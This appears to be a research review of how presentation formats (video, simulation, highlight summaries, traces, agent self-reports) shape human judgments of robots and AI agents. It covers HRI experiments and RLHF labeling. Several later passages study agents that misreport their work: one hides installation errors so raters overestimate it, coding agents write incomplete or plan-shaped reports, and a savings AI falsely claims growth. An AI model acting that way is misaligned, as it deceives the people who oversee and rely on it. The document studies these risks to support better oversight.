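# How the presentation of agent behavior shapes human judgments of it

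## What people see when they judge an agent

In computer science, an agent is a robot or program that chooses actions to carry out a task. Examples include warehouse robots and programs that play video games, write code or buy tickets through a web browser. Participants in experiments rate agents, paid labelers compare them, customers accept or refuse their work, and overseers decide whether to stop them. This report calls all of these people raters. The presentation is what a rater sees of the agent's behavior, such as a video, a handful of clips, a log or a page of text. It rarely contains everything the agent did, and researchers in robotics, human-computer interaction and explainable AI have found that people can judge the same behavior differently depending on the presentation.

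### One trip down a corridor

In an invented example, a chest-high delivery robot rolls out of an elevator with a parcel for room 214. A woman comes towards it halfway down the corridor. The robot keeps to the middle until it is about three meters from her, then swerves and passes with a little under a meter to spare. It stops at the wrong door, room 212, for ten seconds, then moves on and leaves the parcel at 214. The trip takes about a minute.

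The robot's trajectory is the full sequence of situations it met and actions it took. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. A rater can watch the whole trajectory in a minute, but nobody can watch the policy, because it also covers all the trips the robot has not made, such as one with a child in the corridor.

Many agents learn their policies through reinforcement learning, trial and error guided by a numerical score called the reward. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which the agent acts, the environment returns a reward and a new situation, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count slightly less. For example, the corridor robot might earn 10 points for a delivery, lose 0.1 for every second and lose 20 for a collision.

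The Q-value of an action is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action in that situation and follows its policy afterwards. When the robot is three meters from the woman, swerving means about 23 more seconds of driving and a 1% chance of a collision, so its Q-value (ignoring the discount on later rewards) is 10 − 2.3 − 0.2 = 7.5. Going straight saves three seconds but has a 15% chance of a collision, so its Q-value is 10 − 2 − 3 = 5. The robot swerves because swerving has the higher Q-value, and neither value takes into account whether the woman minds.

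Two kinds of explanation use this machinery. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a decision, which here might be the woman's outline in the robot's camera picture. Reward decomposition splits expected reward by source, so the 7.5 appears as separate bars for the delivery, the time and the risk of a collision.

### The formats

The woman meets the robot in person, so she hears its motors, sees how much room she has, and can change what it does next by stepping aside. Someone who watches a video of the same trip can't change anything. In a simulation, the rater can influence the robot by steering a figure through a virtual corridor, but the encounter is less realistic. Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, compared all of these formats for a wheeled robot in a laboratory. Neither their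 videos nor their simulation had sound, because realistic audio was too hard to generate, so a rater judging the corridor robot under the same conditions would not hear its motors.

The camera's position also affects what people see. An overhead view clearly shows the robot's path, the gap and the pointless stop at 212, but the robot looks like a small shape moving along a floor plan, and its late swerve looks like a tidy curve. From the woman's position, the robot grows to fill much of the view, and the lateness of the swerve stands out most. The robot then passes behind her, so this view never shows it stopping at the wrong door.

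If the minute is cut down to three clips showing the elevator, the pass and the drop-off, each clip is accurate, but the cut leaves out the wrong door, which came between the second and the third. A highlight summary is also a short set of clips, but an algorithm chooses them to convey how the agent behaves in general. It often selects moments where the outcome of the chosen action "had a big impact", as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) puts it. Selection is useful because people cannot review what an agent does in every possible situation.

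A text summary is also meant to convey the agent's policy. For *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) ran agents through 50 episodes each in small grid worlds, described every observation and action in writing, and had a language model summarize each agent's habits from those descriptions. A summary of the delivery robot might read "keeps to the middle of the corridor and gives way late", which no single video could establish. However, the reader has to trust that the language model did not make the pattern up, a risk that Admoni and colleagues acknowledge.

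Two other formats apply mainly to software agents. A trace is a step-by-step record of actions, stated reasoning and screenshots that a user can inspect. The robot's equivalent would be a timed log, with the stop at 212 recorded several hundred lines down. A self-report is the agent's own account of what it did, given in a closing message. The robot's might read, "Delivered parcel to room 214 at 10:42. No collisions." Both statements are true, but they leave out the swerve and the wrong door.

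Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish an agent's actions from its plans and reports. The surrounding software records the actions as they happen, without the agent choosing the wording, while the agent writes the plans and reports itself. A trace therefore mixes two kinds of evidence, since its list of actions is a recording and its stated reasoning is the agent's own text.

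These formats differ in fidelity, which is how closely judgments made from a presentation match those made with full access to the behavior. Fidelity depends on the question being judged. For example, the robot's report has excellent fidelity for judging whether the parcel arrived, but almost none for judging whether the robot startled anyone.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks. Models given the full record got 92.7% right, and models given only the agent's accumulated reports got 52.0% right. Because the readers were models, the gap measures what the reports contain, but not how much a busy human supervisor would take from them.

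### Same behavior, different view

Most of the experiments hold the robot's behavior fixed and vary how it is presented, so any change in people's judgments must come from the presentation.

The closest real counterpart to the corridor is *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Its 24 participants watched in virtual reality as a robot drove through a group of pedestrians. Each participant saw identical paths from overhead, from the nearest pedestrian's position and from the farthest pedestrian's position. The robot always passed the nearest pedestrian at 0.95 meters. People rated it as more disturbing from the near position than from overhead, but their ratings of its sociability (warm, likeable and so on) did not differ reliably between those two views. A change of presentation can therefore shift one judgment and leave a related one more or less unchanged.

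Live encounters are harder to keep the same for every participant, because each person affects what happens. Tsoi and colleagues addressed this by putting cameras on the people who met their robot and showing each recording to someone else. They had 160 participants in four groups: live, video of the live sessions, simulation, and video of the simulated sessions. Each viewer saw the same robot behavior as the participant whose recording they watched, but the behavior was only similar between the laboratory and the simulation, because the robot made a new trip each time. Recruitment also differed, with live participants coming through flyers or word of mouth and everyone else from an online panel.

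### What counts as a better judgment

There is no outside answer to whether the woman was comfortable. If overhead viewers find the pass polite and she finds it alarming, neither is wrong about their own impression, although the overhead viewers may be poor guides to how people in corridors will feel. By contrast, anyone can check whether the parcel reached room 214 or whether a prediction came true.

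In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked 124 people without AI training to predict which target an agent would attack at 14 points in a simple strategy game. Participants saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither, and the researchers checked their predictions against the agent's actual moves. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) gave 147 people a summary of an agent's policy and asked what the agent would do in situations the summary had left out. This is a harder test because remembering the examples is not enough.

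The distinction between the two kinds of question is less clear in practice. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant using a web-browsing agent noticed that it had found five of six matching recipes and called that "probably good enough".

Studies also measure different things, and a presentation can do well on one measure and badly on another. Accuracy is how often raters are right, which can be measured only where an independent correct answer exists. Confidence is how sure they feel, preference is which presentation they like, and time is how long they take to judge. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to rank four ways of reviewing an agent's work, the full trace ranked last on average for overall preference but first for help with checking. Among the three condensed designs, the one with the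 highest accuracy also took the longest to use.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behavior. The two can differ, as when someone relies on a system they distrust because they have no alternative. Overreliance means accepting an agent's output or behavior as right when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

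A single accuracy figure can hide how well a rater judges right outputs and how well they judge wrong ones. A rater who accepts everything scores 100% on right outputs and 0% on wrong ones, so their overall accuracy equals the agent's success rate. If 90 deliveries in 100 succeed, the rater is 90% accurate without having looked at any of them. A presentation that simply makes people more likely to accept outputs will therefore raise overall accuracy whenever the agent is right more than half the time.

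This happens with real participants. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right in exactly 75% of cases. All of them saw the system's overall verdict, and half also saw the separate verdicts it had reached from the photographs and from the specifications. The table compares both groups with three imaginary raters. The participants' overall figures follow from the two columns before them.

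| Rater | Correct when the AI is right | Correct when the AI is wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Participants, overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% | 62.8% |
| Participants, separate verdicts added | 74.7% | 35.8% | 65.0% |

People scored 2.2 points higher with the richer display (last column), but the difference was not statistically significant. The middle columns show that they also accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, and so caught fewer errors. With either display, people did worse overall than if they had accepted all the advice. The score on wrong outputs is therefore the one to check when a presentation is claimed to improve accuracy.

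### How ratings train agents

Some judgments feed back into the agent. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained game-playing programs and simulated robots this way. Their system cut pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's behavior and put them in front of a person, who picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare. The choice is a preference label. A second program, the reward model, then learned to assign a reward to each moment so that the clips people chose would tend to have the higher totals. If clips A and B have totals $R_A$ and $R_B$, the model's probability that a person prefers A is

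$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

If two clips have equal total rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A is 50%, and if A's total is one point higher, the chance is about 73%. The agent trained on the reward model's scores, people compared clips of its new behavior, and the process repeated. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, so the reward model had to extrapolate to the rest.

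Developers of language models use much the same method with written answers in place of clips, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. In robotics, *CHOP* (2026) collects labels on alternative paths for a robot, including the one it took. *No Free Checker* (2026) traces a shift from human judges to learned or simulated stand-ins. A learned stand-in still gets its standards from labels that somebody based on a presentation. If the corridor robot's labelers compare overhead clips, they have very little information about how the swerve felt to the woman, and the reward model has even less.

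## Three views of what presentation does to judgment

Researchers disagree about how much presentation matters, partly because they face different problems. A roboticist who wants to know which side people prefer a robot to approach from cannot run hundreds of live sessions. A buyer comparing two self-driving systems has more footage than anyone could watch. A developer who trains an agent on human ratings has to consider what the agent will learn from the raters' mistakes. Each problem has led to a different view of presentation, labeled here the stand-in view, the selection view and the appearance view, though few of the researchers would say they belong to a camp.

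### The stand-in view

Live trials with robots are slow. *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods* (Woods, Walters and colleagues, 2006) makes the case for video. The team's largest well-controlled live study until then had involved 28 people and taken about two months. A robot in a live trial has to behave the same way every time, and the idea behind the trial may still turn out to be wrong. A video can reach more people, several at a time if necessary, and everyone sees exactly the same behavior. If participants suggest a change, the researchers can record one new scene. They can also try an idea on video before committing to months of live sessions.

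Woods and colleagues expected video to be worse than a live encounter, and wrote that it "should not be seen as a replacement for live trials". They thought it would be close enough for some questions, but guessed that it would do worse the more a person and a robot respond to each other. They pointed to research on babies, who play happily with their mothers over a live video link but become very distressed when they watch a recording, because the recorded mother no longer reacts to them. A recording of a robot bringing the remote control to someone in an armchair loses less, because the person is not reacting much.

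Video should also work better for comparisons than for absolute ratings. Suppose that people who meet the corridor robot in person give its late swerve 3 out of 7 for comfort and an earlier swerve 5, while people who watch on video give 4 and 6. The video viewers are a poor guide to how comfortable the robot is, but they correctly identify the better swerve. The rating $R$ of a behavior $b$ in a medium $m$ can be split into three parts:

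$$R(b, m) = q(b) + s(m) + d(b, m)$$

Here $q$ is what the behavior itself contributes, $s$ is a shift that the medium applies to every behavior, and $d$ is the medium's extra effect on this particular behavior. Comparing two behaviors in the same medium cancels $s$ but not $d$, so the stand-in view holds only if differences in $d$ are small. They would not be small if, for example, the earlier swerve made the motors whine and the video had no sound.

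Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, pooled studies that compared physically present robots with versions on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no significant overall difference in how humanlike or socially present the robots seemed, or in how engaged people were. However, the results varied much more than chance would explain, so physical presence could still matter a lot in some settings. The team concluded that researchers should ask when it matters rather than whether it does. Researchers have used online studies to validate many of the field's questionnaires, so if robots on screens are a poor guide to physical ones, studies that use those questionnaires with physical robots are affected too.

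### The selection view

Viewers of a faithful recording may give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Ordinary footage is also a poor sample of what an agent can do, because it mostly shows whatever happens most often. A viewer who watches a car on a clear highway learns very little about what it will do when another driver cuts in. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) makes the same argument on the grounds that viewers have limited time and some scenarios reveal more than others.

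The remedy is a highlight summary, which focuses on moments where the agent's choice matters most. Amir and Amir compare theirs to the highlight videos that sports scouting agencies make of players, but they say a summary of an agent should include its failures, while those videos tend to show only successes.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) use a similar idea in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. They call a situation a critical state when the agent's choice of action matters a great deal. Speeding up slightly, for example, hardly matters on an empty highway but matters a great deal when the vehicle in front brakes hard. They want people to have appropriate trust in an agent, which may mean refusing to use it. A passenger who hears that a car has driven a million miles without an accident still doesn't know which situations it can't handle.

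According to Huang and colleagues, a passenger who has seen a summary of the car's critical states can work out when to take the wheel. She can leave the car alone if a situation doesn't seem critical, or if it does but she has already seen the car deal correctly with something similar. If it seems critical and nothing like it was in the summary, she should take over, because the car probably doesn't recognize the danger. To do this, she has to know the task well and notice that something was missing from the summary, and Huang and colleagues regard that burden as the main drawback of their approach.

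People also differ in how they use examples to predict what an agent will do in new situations. Lage and colleagues consider viewers who infer the agent's goal and predict its actions from that, and viewers who recall the most similar example and expect the same action again. A viewer who has decided that the corridor robot mainly aims to save time can predict that it will cut corners, while one who relies on similar examples needs to have seen it at a corner. A summary designed for one of these viewers may therefore be bad for the other, so the designer needs to understand how the viewer makes predictions as well as how the agent behaves.

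Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, apply similar reasoning to the questions that raters answer. Training on preference labels, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), requires an assumption about how people choose between clips. The usual assumption is that they tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward, but they may judge the quality of the decisions instead.

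These rules can favor different choices for the corridor robot. If it drives straight at the woman and happens to miss her, it earns 10 points for the delivery and loses 2 for the time, a total of 8. If it swerves and also misses her, it earns 7.7. Swerving was still the better decision, because its Q-value is 7.5, against 5 for going straight. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose training raters, or rewording the question, so that people use the rule the algorithm assumes. They aim to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want.

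### The appearance view

A clear display can also make people feel they have checked something when they haven't. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some people who accepted wrong answers said the agent's steps looked reasonable. Others were reassured because the display included supporting evidence. Neither is a good reason, since a sensible plan can contain one badly executed step and a screenshot can support the wrong claim. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think designers face a dilemma, because a list of steps detailed enough to reveal the errors is too long to read, and a short summary can hide them. They conclude that the usual practice of describing and summarizing an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability".

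Their own improved interface also had this problem. It raised people's confidence most when they had accepted a wrong answer. The researchers suspect its green check marks may have contributed. The check marks were based on the agent's own record, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as complete still got one. One participant predicted there would be too many requirements to check them all, but was glad to have the list anyway.

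Mistakes like these do more damage when they become training data. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point out that raters can reward only what they believe happened. In their example, an agent installs software and can redirect error messages so the user never sees them. A screen without errors might mean that the installation worked, that the agent did nothing, or that it failed and hid the failure. If raters assume that a screen without errors means success, training teaches the agent to hide errors.

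Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent's behavior makes raters overestimate it more than they otherwise would. They also describe overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real performance to make a good impression. The corridor robot would do this if it took a longer route so the camera could see it driving politely. In both cases, raters can draw sensible conclusions from what they see and still reward the wrong thing. Lang and colleagues think it may help to have the training algorithm account for what raters can't see, although in some cases the labels don't contain the missing information.

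### Holding more than one view

These views are mostly about different questions, so one person can hold all of them. The manager of the building with the corridor robot might use video to decide which of two swerves visitors prefer. She might ask for highlights before allowing the robot into a crowded lobby, because an ordinary week of footage shows few crowds. She might still refuse to let the supplier train the robot on ratings of its own delivery reports.

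Researchers also mix the views. Amir and Amir, two of the main supporters of selection, noticed that people's confidence did not always match their ability to judge an agent, and suggested that viewers of a short summary don't know what it left out. This supports the appearance view. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues agree with Amir and Amir that people can't be expected to read everything. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that human feedback partly reflects the interface that collects it, but they think designers can use this effect, which Lang and colleagues consider a danger.

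### Where the views part

The views do make different predictions on five points, and experiments can test each of them.

The best test of whether ratings carry over from one medium to another is to show people several behaviors both live and on video. If live participants and video viewers put the behaviors in the same order, by similar margins, that supports the stand-in view. If the order changes, that counts against it, especially for questions where the person only has to watch, since video should do best there. The change would support the appearance view if researchers could trace it to something in the display, such as missing sound. Failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence for the stand-in view, because a small study can easily miss a real one. Its supporters need results precise enough to rule out any difference that would matter.

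The next dispute is whether selection informs or misleads. Researchers can show people either highlights or the same amount of ordinary footage, then ask them to pick the better of two agents or predict what an agent will do in a new situation. Greater accuracy with highlights would support the selection view. The appearance view would gain if highlights made a weak agent look as good as a strong one, and there are two reasons to think they might:

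- *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that a highlight algorithm is likely to pick similar moments for different agents. Two agents may act alike in those moments even if one is much better overall.
- Amir and Amir warn that the algorithm relies on the agent's own estimates of what is important. A corridor robot that has never learned that glass doors are solid would see nothing important about driving towards one, so the clip that a buyer most needs would be missing.

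The effect of presentation may also depend on what people are judging. Someone who watches five near misses in a row learns how the robot handles them, but may think they happen more often than they do.

The dispute about explanations is whether they raise accuracy. To test this, researchers need to score people's judgments of right and wrong outputs separately and record their confidence. The selection view predicts that people given a good explanation will catch more errors without rejecting more correct work. The appearance view predicts that they will catch about as many errors as they would without one but feel more confident, especially when they are wrong. People might also reach the same accuracy in less time, a benefit that could disappear if the extra confidence leads them to check less carefully next time.

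Whether an agent can be trusted to describe itself is a newer question. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich observe that research on trust in automation assumed a designer had chosen what the operator would see, whereas a coding agent writes its own account. Every summary leaves things out, but a report can reasonably stand in for the log if its claims are true and its omissions don't change what the reader does next. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* tests the second condition by comparing the instructions that follow from a report alone with those that follow once the missing facts are restored. Evidence that reports become less faithful when the work goes off course would support the appearance view. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich look for this by checking whether a report resembles the original plan more closely as the agent's actions depart from that plan.

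Finally, training may teach an agent to exploit what the display hides. Researchers can test this by training one agent on ratings from a partial display and another on ratings from a full display, then measuring how well each actually performs. If both perform equally well, the partial display was good enough for that task. The appearance view predicts that the first agent's ratings will keep rising while its actual performance stalls or falls. If a better display then closed the gap, that would support the selection view too.

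Evidence of exploitation would be an overestimate that grows during training. A constant error would not be enough, because raters who overrate every clip by one point still choose the same clips, so the agent learns the same thing. The overestimate might grow faster in practice than the theory suggests, because Lang and colleagues assume that what raters see depends only on what happened, not on anything the agent tells them. They mention but don't analyze an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the money is growing.

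## Whether video and simulation can stand in for a live robot

In an early test of whether video can stand in for a live robot, Woods and colleagues sat 15 people in an armchair, one at a time, and had a wheeled robot bring each of them a TV remote from the front, the left and the right. Each person also watched the same approaches on video, with an actor in the chair. Fourteen people named a favorite direction both in person and on video. Seven chose the right, six the left and one the front in both cases, but six of the fourteen gave a different answer on video than in person.

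Video therefore predicted the group's preferences well, but not those of individuals. The direction people liked best was the same in the video and live trials for 57% of them, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Agreement about the worst direction was higher, at 85%, but chance alone would produce 74% because almost everyone disliked the frontal approach in both media. Woods and colleagues had expected people to prefer the front, where they could see the robot the whole time, and the group's video results would still have been enough to show that this was wrong.

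The team ran a follow-up with 42 people, this time in a rented apartment because some participants in the pilot had felt tense in the conference room. The robot now brought a snack. Each person went through two of four situations, such as sitting at a table or standing against a wall, both live and on video. Live and video comfort ratings agreed well. In both, people at the table felt most comfortable when the robot came from the front left or front right, and least comfortable when it came from behind. People standing against the wall liked a head-on approach least, rating it 3.33 out of 5 live and 3.62 on video, compared with 4.05 to 4.29 for the angled approaches.

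Video and live ratings of the robot's efficiency at the table agreed less well. On video, people rated approaches from the front as more efficient than those from behind (p = .003, meaning that differences at least this large would turn up about three times in a thousand if direction made no difference). In person, they saw no clear difference between the directions (p = .52). A researcher who used only the video would have reported an advantage that people in the room didn't notice. Camera position may explain the discrepancy, because the video opened with a wide shot of the robot's path.

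However, a clear result in one medium and an unclear one in the other don't show that the media differ. When the team compared live and video efficiency ratings directly, only one of the five directions differed (p = .03). With five independent tests, the probability that at least one will fall below .05 by chance is 23%. The good agreement on comfort is also less convincing because the same people gave both sets of ratings. Someone who has just said that an approach from behind is uncomfortable may say so again to be consistent.

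### A robot in the room

Many roboticists expect a physical robot to affect people more strongly than the same robot on a screen, an idea they call the embodiment hypothesis. Esterwood and colleagues trace the name to philosophers such as Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who argued that our own bodies shape how we think. The robotics version is about the robot's body, and predicts that people will engage more with a physical robot and enjoy the interaction more. Critics reply that what a robot does may matter as much as whether it is physically there.

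There was little evidence on this question for a long time. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed experiments on robots in the room, robots on screens and virtual characters. Only four of those experiments compared people's impressions of a humanoid robot in the room with their impressions of one on video, according to *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life* (Mara, Stein and colleagues, 2021).

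In one of the best-known experiments, which Tsoi and colleagues also discuss, people moved books around for a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. The robot could respond to them in both cases, and people greeted it and cooperated with it either way. But when it was physically there, they were more likely to carry out an unusual request and kept further away from it. Adding a second video feed from above, to make up for the missing depth, didn't remove the difference. This is good evidence for the embodiment hypothesis because it comes from people's behavior as well as their questionnaire answers.

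Mara and colleagues had 119 people at an Austrian museum watch, without taking part, a conversation of about four and a half minutes between an actor and Roboy, a child-sized humanoid robot controlled by a hidden technician. One group saw the scene live. The others saw a recording, filmed from where the live audience sat, through a virtual reality headset, on a 3D screen or on an ordinary screen. The live group felt closest to the action, averaging 4.88 out of 7 on questions such as whether Roboy seemed within their grasp. The averages were 4.48 for the headset, 3.86 for the 3D screen and 3.43 for the ordinary screen.

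That sense of closeness made little difference to what people thought of Roboy. The groups didn't differ significantly in how eerie or likable they found it, or in whether they would buy one. They did differ in how humanlike they found it. The live group gave it the highest rating, 3.53, and the headset group unexpectedly gave it the lowest, 2.91, with both screen groups in between. The headset matched the live show best on closeness but worst on humanlikeness, so a more immersive medium isn't always a more faithful one.

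Mara and colleagues warn that they planned the experiment to detect only medium or large effects. If all three recordings had shifted people's ratings by the same amount, that shift would have had to be about 0.7 standard deviations, or most of a point on scales like theirs, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment could easily have missed a half-point shift in how eerie a robot seems.

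The effects of small details of movement may be especially likely to change on video. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025) had ten people watch a robot arm move a piece in a board game, both in person and on video. The arm always followed the same path, but the researchers varied its speed or its pauses, changing one stage of the movement at a time. In person, the arm seemed more alive when it withdrew faster after putting the piece down, and more intelligent when it paused longer before lifting the piece. Neither effect was significant on video, though people watching the video did think that an arm that withdrew quickly wanted its opponent to take the piece.

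Tashiro and colleagues conclude that video weakens the general impressions that timing creates. This is a reasonable guess, but their data barely support it. They compared six variations on seven measures, for 42 tests in each medium, and found two results below .05 live and one on video. Chance alone would produce about two in each medium.

### Taking part

The four groups in the experiment by Tsoi and colleagues (live, simulation, video of the live robot and video of the simulation) judged the robot in two tasks. In the first, the robot led a person around obstacles made of large toy blocks. In the second, a pretend art heist, it led the person to each of four pictures, displayed a request to count something in the picture, drove away and came back when the person had finished.

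In the first task, people who watched a recording of the real robot rated it more competent than people who had followed it did (5.05 out of 7 against 4.65). In the art task, people who took part rated it more competent than people who watched did (5.56 against 5.20, with the laboratory and simulation combined). For the real robot alone, the published averages work out to about 5.6 for taking part and 5.3 for watching.

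Video may understate differences between tasks. In person, people rated the robot about 0.9 points more competent in the art task than in the following task. On video, they still rated it higher in the art task, but only by about 0.2 points, because video lowered the art rating and raised the following rating. Subtracting a fixed amount from every video rating would not have fixed this. The effects were small, though, and Tsoi and colleagues analyzed each task separately, so they didn't test whether the gap changed by more than chance would explain.

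Discomfort did not differ significantly in either task, though two differences came close (both p = .06), in opposite directions. In the following task, people who watched the simulation on video found the robot slightly more discomforting than people who met the real one. In the art task, people who watched the real robot on video found it slightly less discomforting than people who met it.

Simulation had clearer effects. The table combines people who took part with people who watched, and all the differences in it are significant.

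| Measure | Real robot | Simulated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Competence, following task (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.55 |
| Ability to read people, following task (1–5) | 2.23 | 2.56 |
| Ability to read people, art task (1–5) | 2.47 | 2.79 |
| Mental demand on the participant (1–7) | 2.45 | 3.15 |
| Effort (1–7) | 2.51 | 3.18 |
| Frustration (1–7) | 1.68 | 2.21 |

Oddly, people thought the simulated robot understood humans better than the real one did. In the following task, people who took part in the simulation rated this ability about half a point higher than people who met the real robot. Tsoi and colleagues suggest that the human figures in the simulation behaved so simply that there was less to understand. The people who met the real robot were recruited separately, which may also have contributed to the difference. Among those who only watched, all of them online, the gap between the simulated and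 the real robot was about 0.2 points.

Separating the effort ratings of participants and viewers shows that the extra effort in the table comes from operating the simulation. People who walked around with the real robot rated their effort at 1.98, while people who steered a figure with a keyboard rated theirs at 3.53. Among viewers, the simulation took no more effort than the real robot (about 2.8 against 3.05). Watching someone else follow the real robot also took more effort than following it in person. Ratings from people sitting at a computer are therefore a poor measure of how tiring it is to work alongside a robot.

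Simulation can also change how people behave, and therefore how the robot responds. Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, gave 28 people a security job in two university buildings. Two robots patrolled the server rooms and sent alerts when a hacker appeared or a server overheated, and the participant had to decide where to go. Half did this on foot and half on a screen, in a virtual copy of the buildings made from the original plans. The researchers matched each participant's virtual walking speed to their real one.

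Despite this care, the two groups reported significantly different workloads. Interviews and recordings of people thinking aloud suggested that the groups also differed in their strategies, in how they thought the robots worked and in the kind of trust they placed in them. These findings are tentative because each group had only 14 people. But if people in a simulation send the robots fewer problems, or check on them more often, they are not rating the same behavior as people on foot.

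### What people say and what they do

The sharpest contrast between video answers and live behavior comes from a study of a robot dog that can't open a door. In *VID2REAL HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) filmed the robot at a building entrance from a pedestrian's point of view. In one version, the robot only stopped and waited. In the fullest, it turned its head to the pedestrian, asked aloud for help and looked back at the door. Online, 385 people watched these and two other versions, then rated how well the pedestrian's reaction matched what they would have done. The researchers took this rating as a measure of willingness to help.

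The silent robot averaged 3.37 out of 5, a little above the midpoint, and the robot that turned and spoke averaged 4.38. The team then took the robot to the same door and had 26 people walk up to it. Eleven of the 13 people who met the robot that turned and spoke opened the door, compared with one of the 13 who met the silent robot.

Online viewers' ratings of the video correctly predicted which version would get more help. They poorly predicted how often people would help the silent robot, although an average on a five-point scale doesn't convert directly into a share of people. Online viewers had been asked to think about their reaction, and most had seen other versions in which the robot asked for help. A pedestrian who passes a motionless robot may not realize that it needs help. The groups also differed in age, averaging 39 online and 21 at the door.

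Online and in-person ratings of the robot's social intelligence agreed much more closely. Turning and speaking raised them from 3.15 to 3.83 online and from 3.43 to 3.95 in person. The live ratings were somewhat higher, but the improvement was similar (0.68 and 0.52 points). Responses to the video therefore predicted fairly well what people at the door thought of the robot, but were a poor guide to what they would do for it.

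Video can also make a robot seem easier to understand than it is. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) tested five messages, such as "I'm about to turn" and "something is blocking my way". A mobile robot sent them either with colored lights or through a small humanoid robot mounted on top, which could speak and point. Online viewers identified the intended meaning 65% of the time, compared with 35% for visitors who watched the same robot at a museum in Munich.

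The viewing conditions, rather than the physical robot itself, may explain the lower figure in the museum. Online viewers could replay a short, clean clip, while museum visitors watched in groups of 5 to 30, from different angles and with noise around them. A robot in a public building will face conditions like the museum's, so the lower figure is more useful for judging whether people will understand it. The humanoid did better than the lights overall, and the lights' results fell more in the museum. A designer who had compared the two only online would probably have chosen the humanoid, but would have underestimated its advantage.

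Findings on personal space suggest that replacing a live robot with another medium doesn't bias results in a consistent direction, which makes the error harder for researchers to correct. People in the book-moving experiment gave a physical robot more room than one on a screen, but Dallas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people let a robot come closer in the real world than in virtual reality. Older adults' willingness to accept social robots also varied with whether they were introduced to them through text, video, interactive video or a live meeting.

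### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Esterwood and colleagues pooled these mixed results by turning each one into a correlation between the medium and people's responses, where 0 means the medium made no difference. *Physically Present or Virtually Represented* does the same for acceptance, which includes trust, enjoyment and intention to use the robot. It covers 30 studies and 1,944 people, and its overall estimate uses 25 of the studies.

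None of the averages differs significantly from zero. The last column gives the largest average difference consistent with the data. It is the far end of each 95% confidence interval, converted into standard deviations by assuming groups of equal size.

| Outcome | Studies pooled | Average correlation | 95% interval | Largest difference still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 11 | −0.015 | −0.18 to 0.15 | 0.36 |
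| Social presence | 9 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Engagement | 9 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Acceptance | 25 | 0.07 | −0.02 to 0.16 | 0.32 |

The abstract of *Physically Present or Virtually Represented* gives the figure for acceptance as r² = 0.07, but this is almost certainly the average correlation, r, because the interval extends below zero and a squared correlation can't be negative. Esterwood and colleagues make the same mistake in their text, although their tables correctly show an average r. A correlation of 0.07 means that the medium accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in people's responses, while an r² of 0.07 would mean 7%.

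The pooled results rule out a large average effect on acceptance and human-likeness. They rule out very little for social presence and engagement, where the interval includes an effect of 0.9 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions in psychology. Esterwood and colleagues call robots on screens "viable alternatives" to physical ones, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

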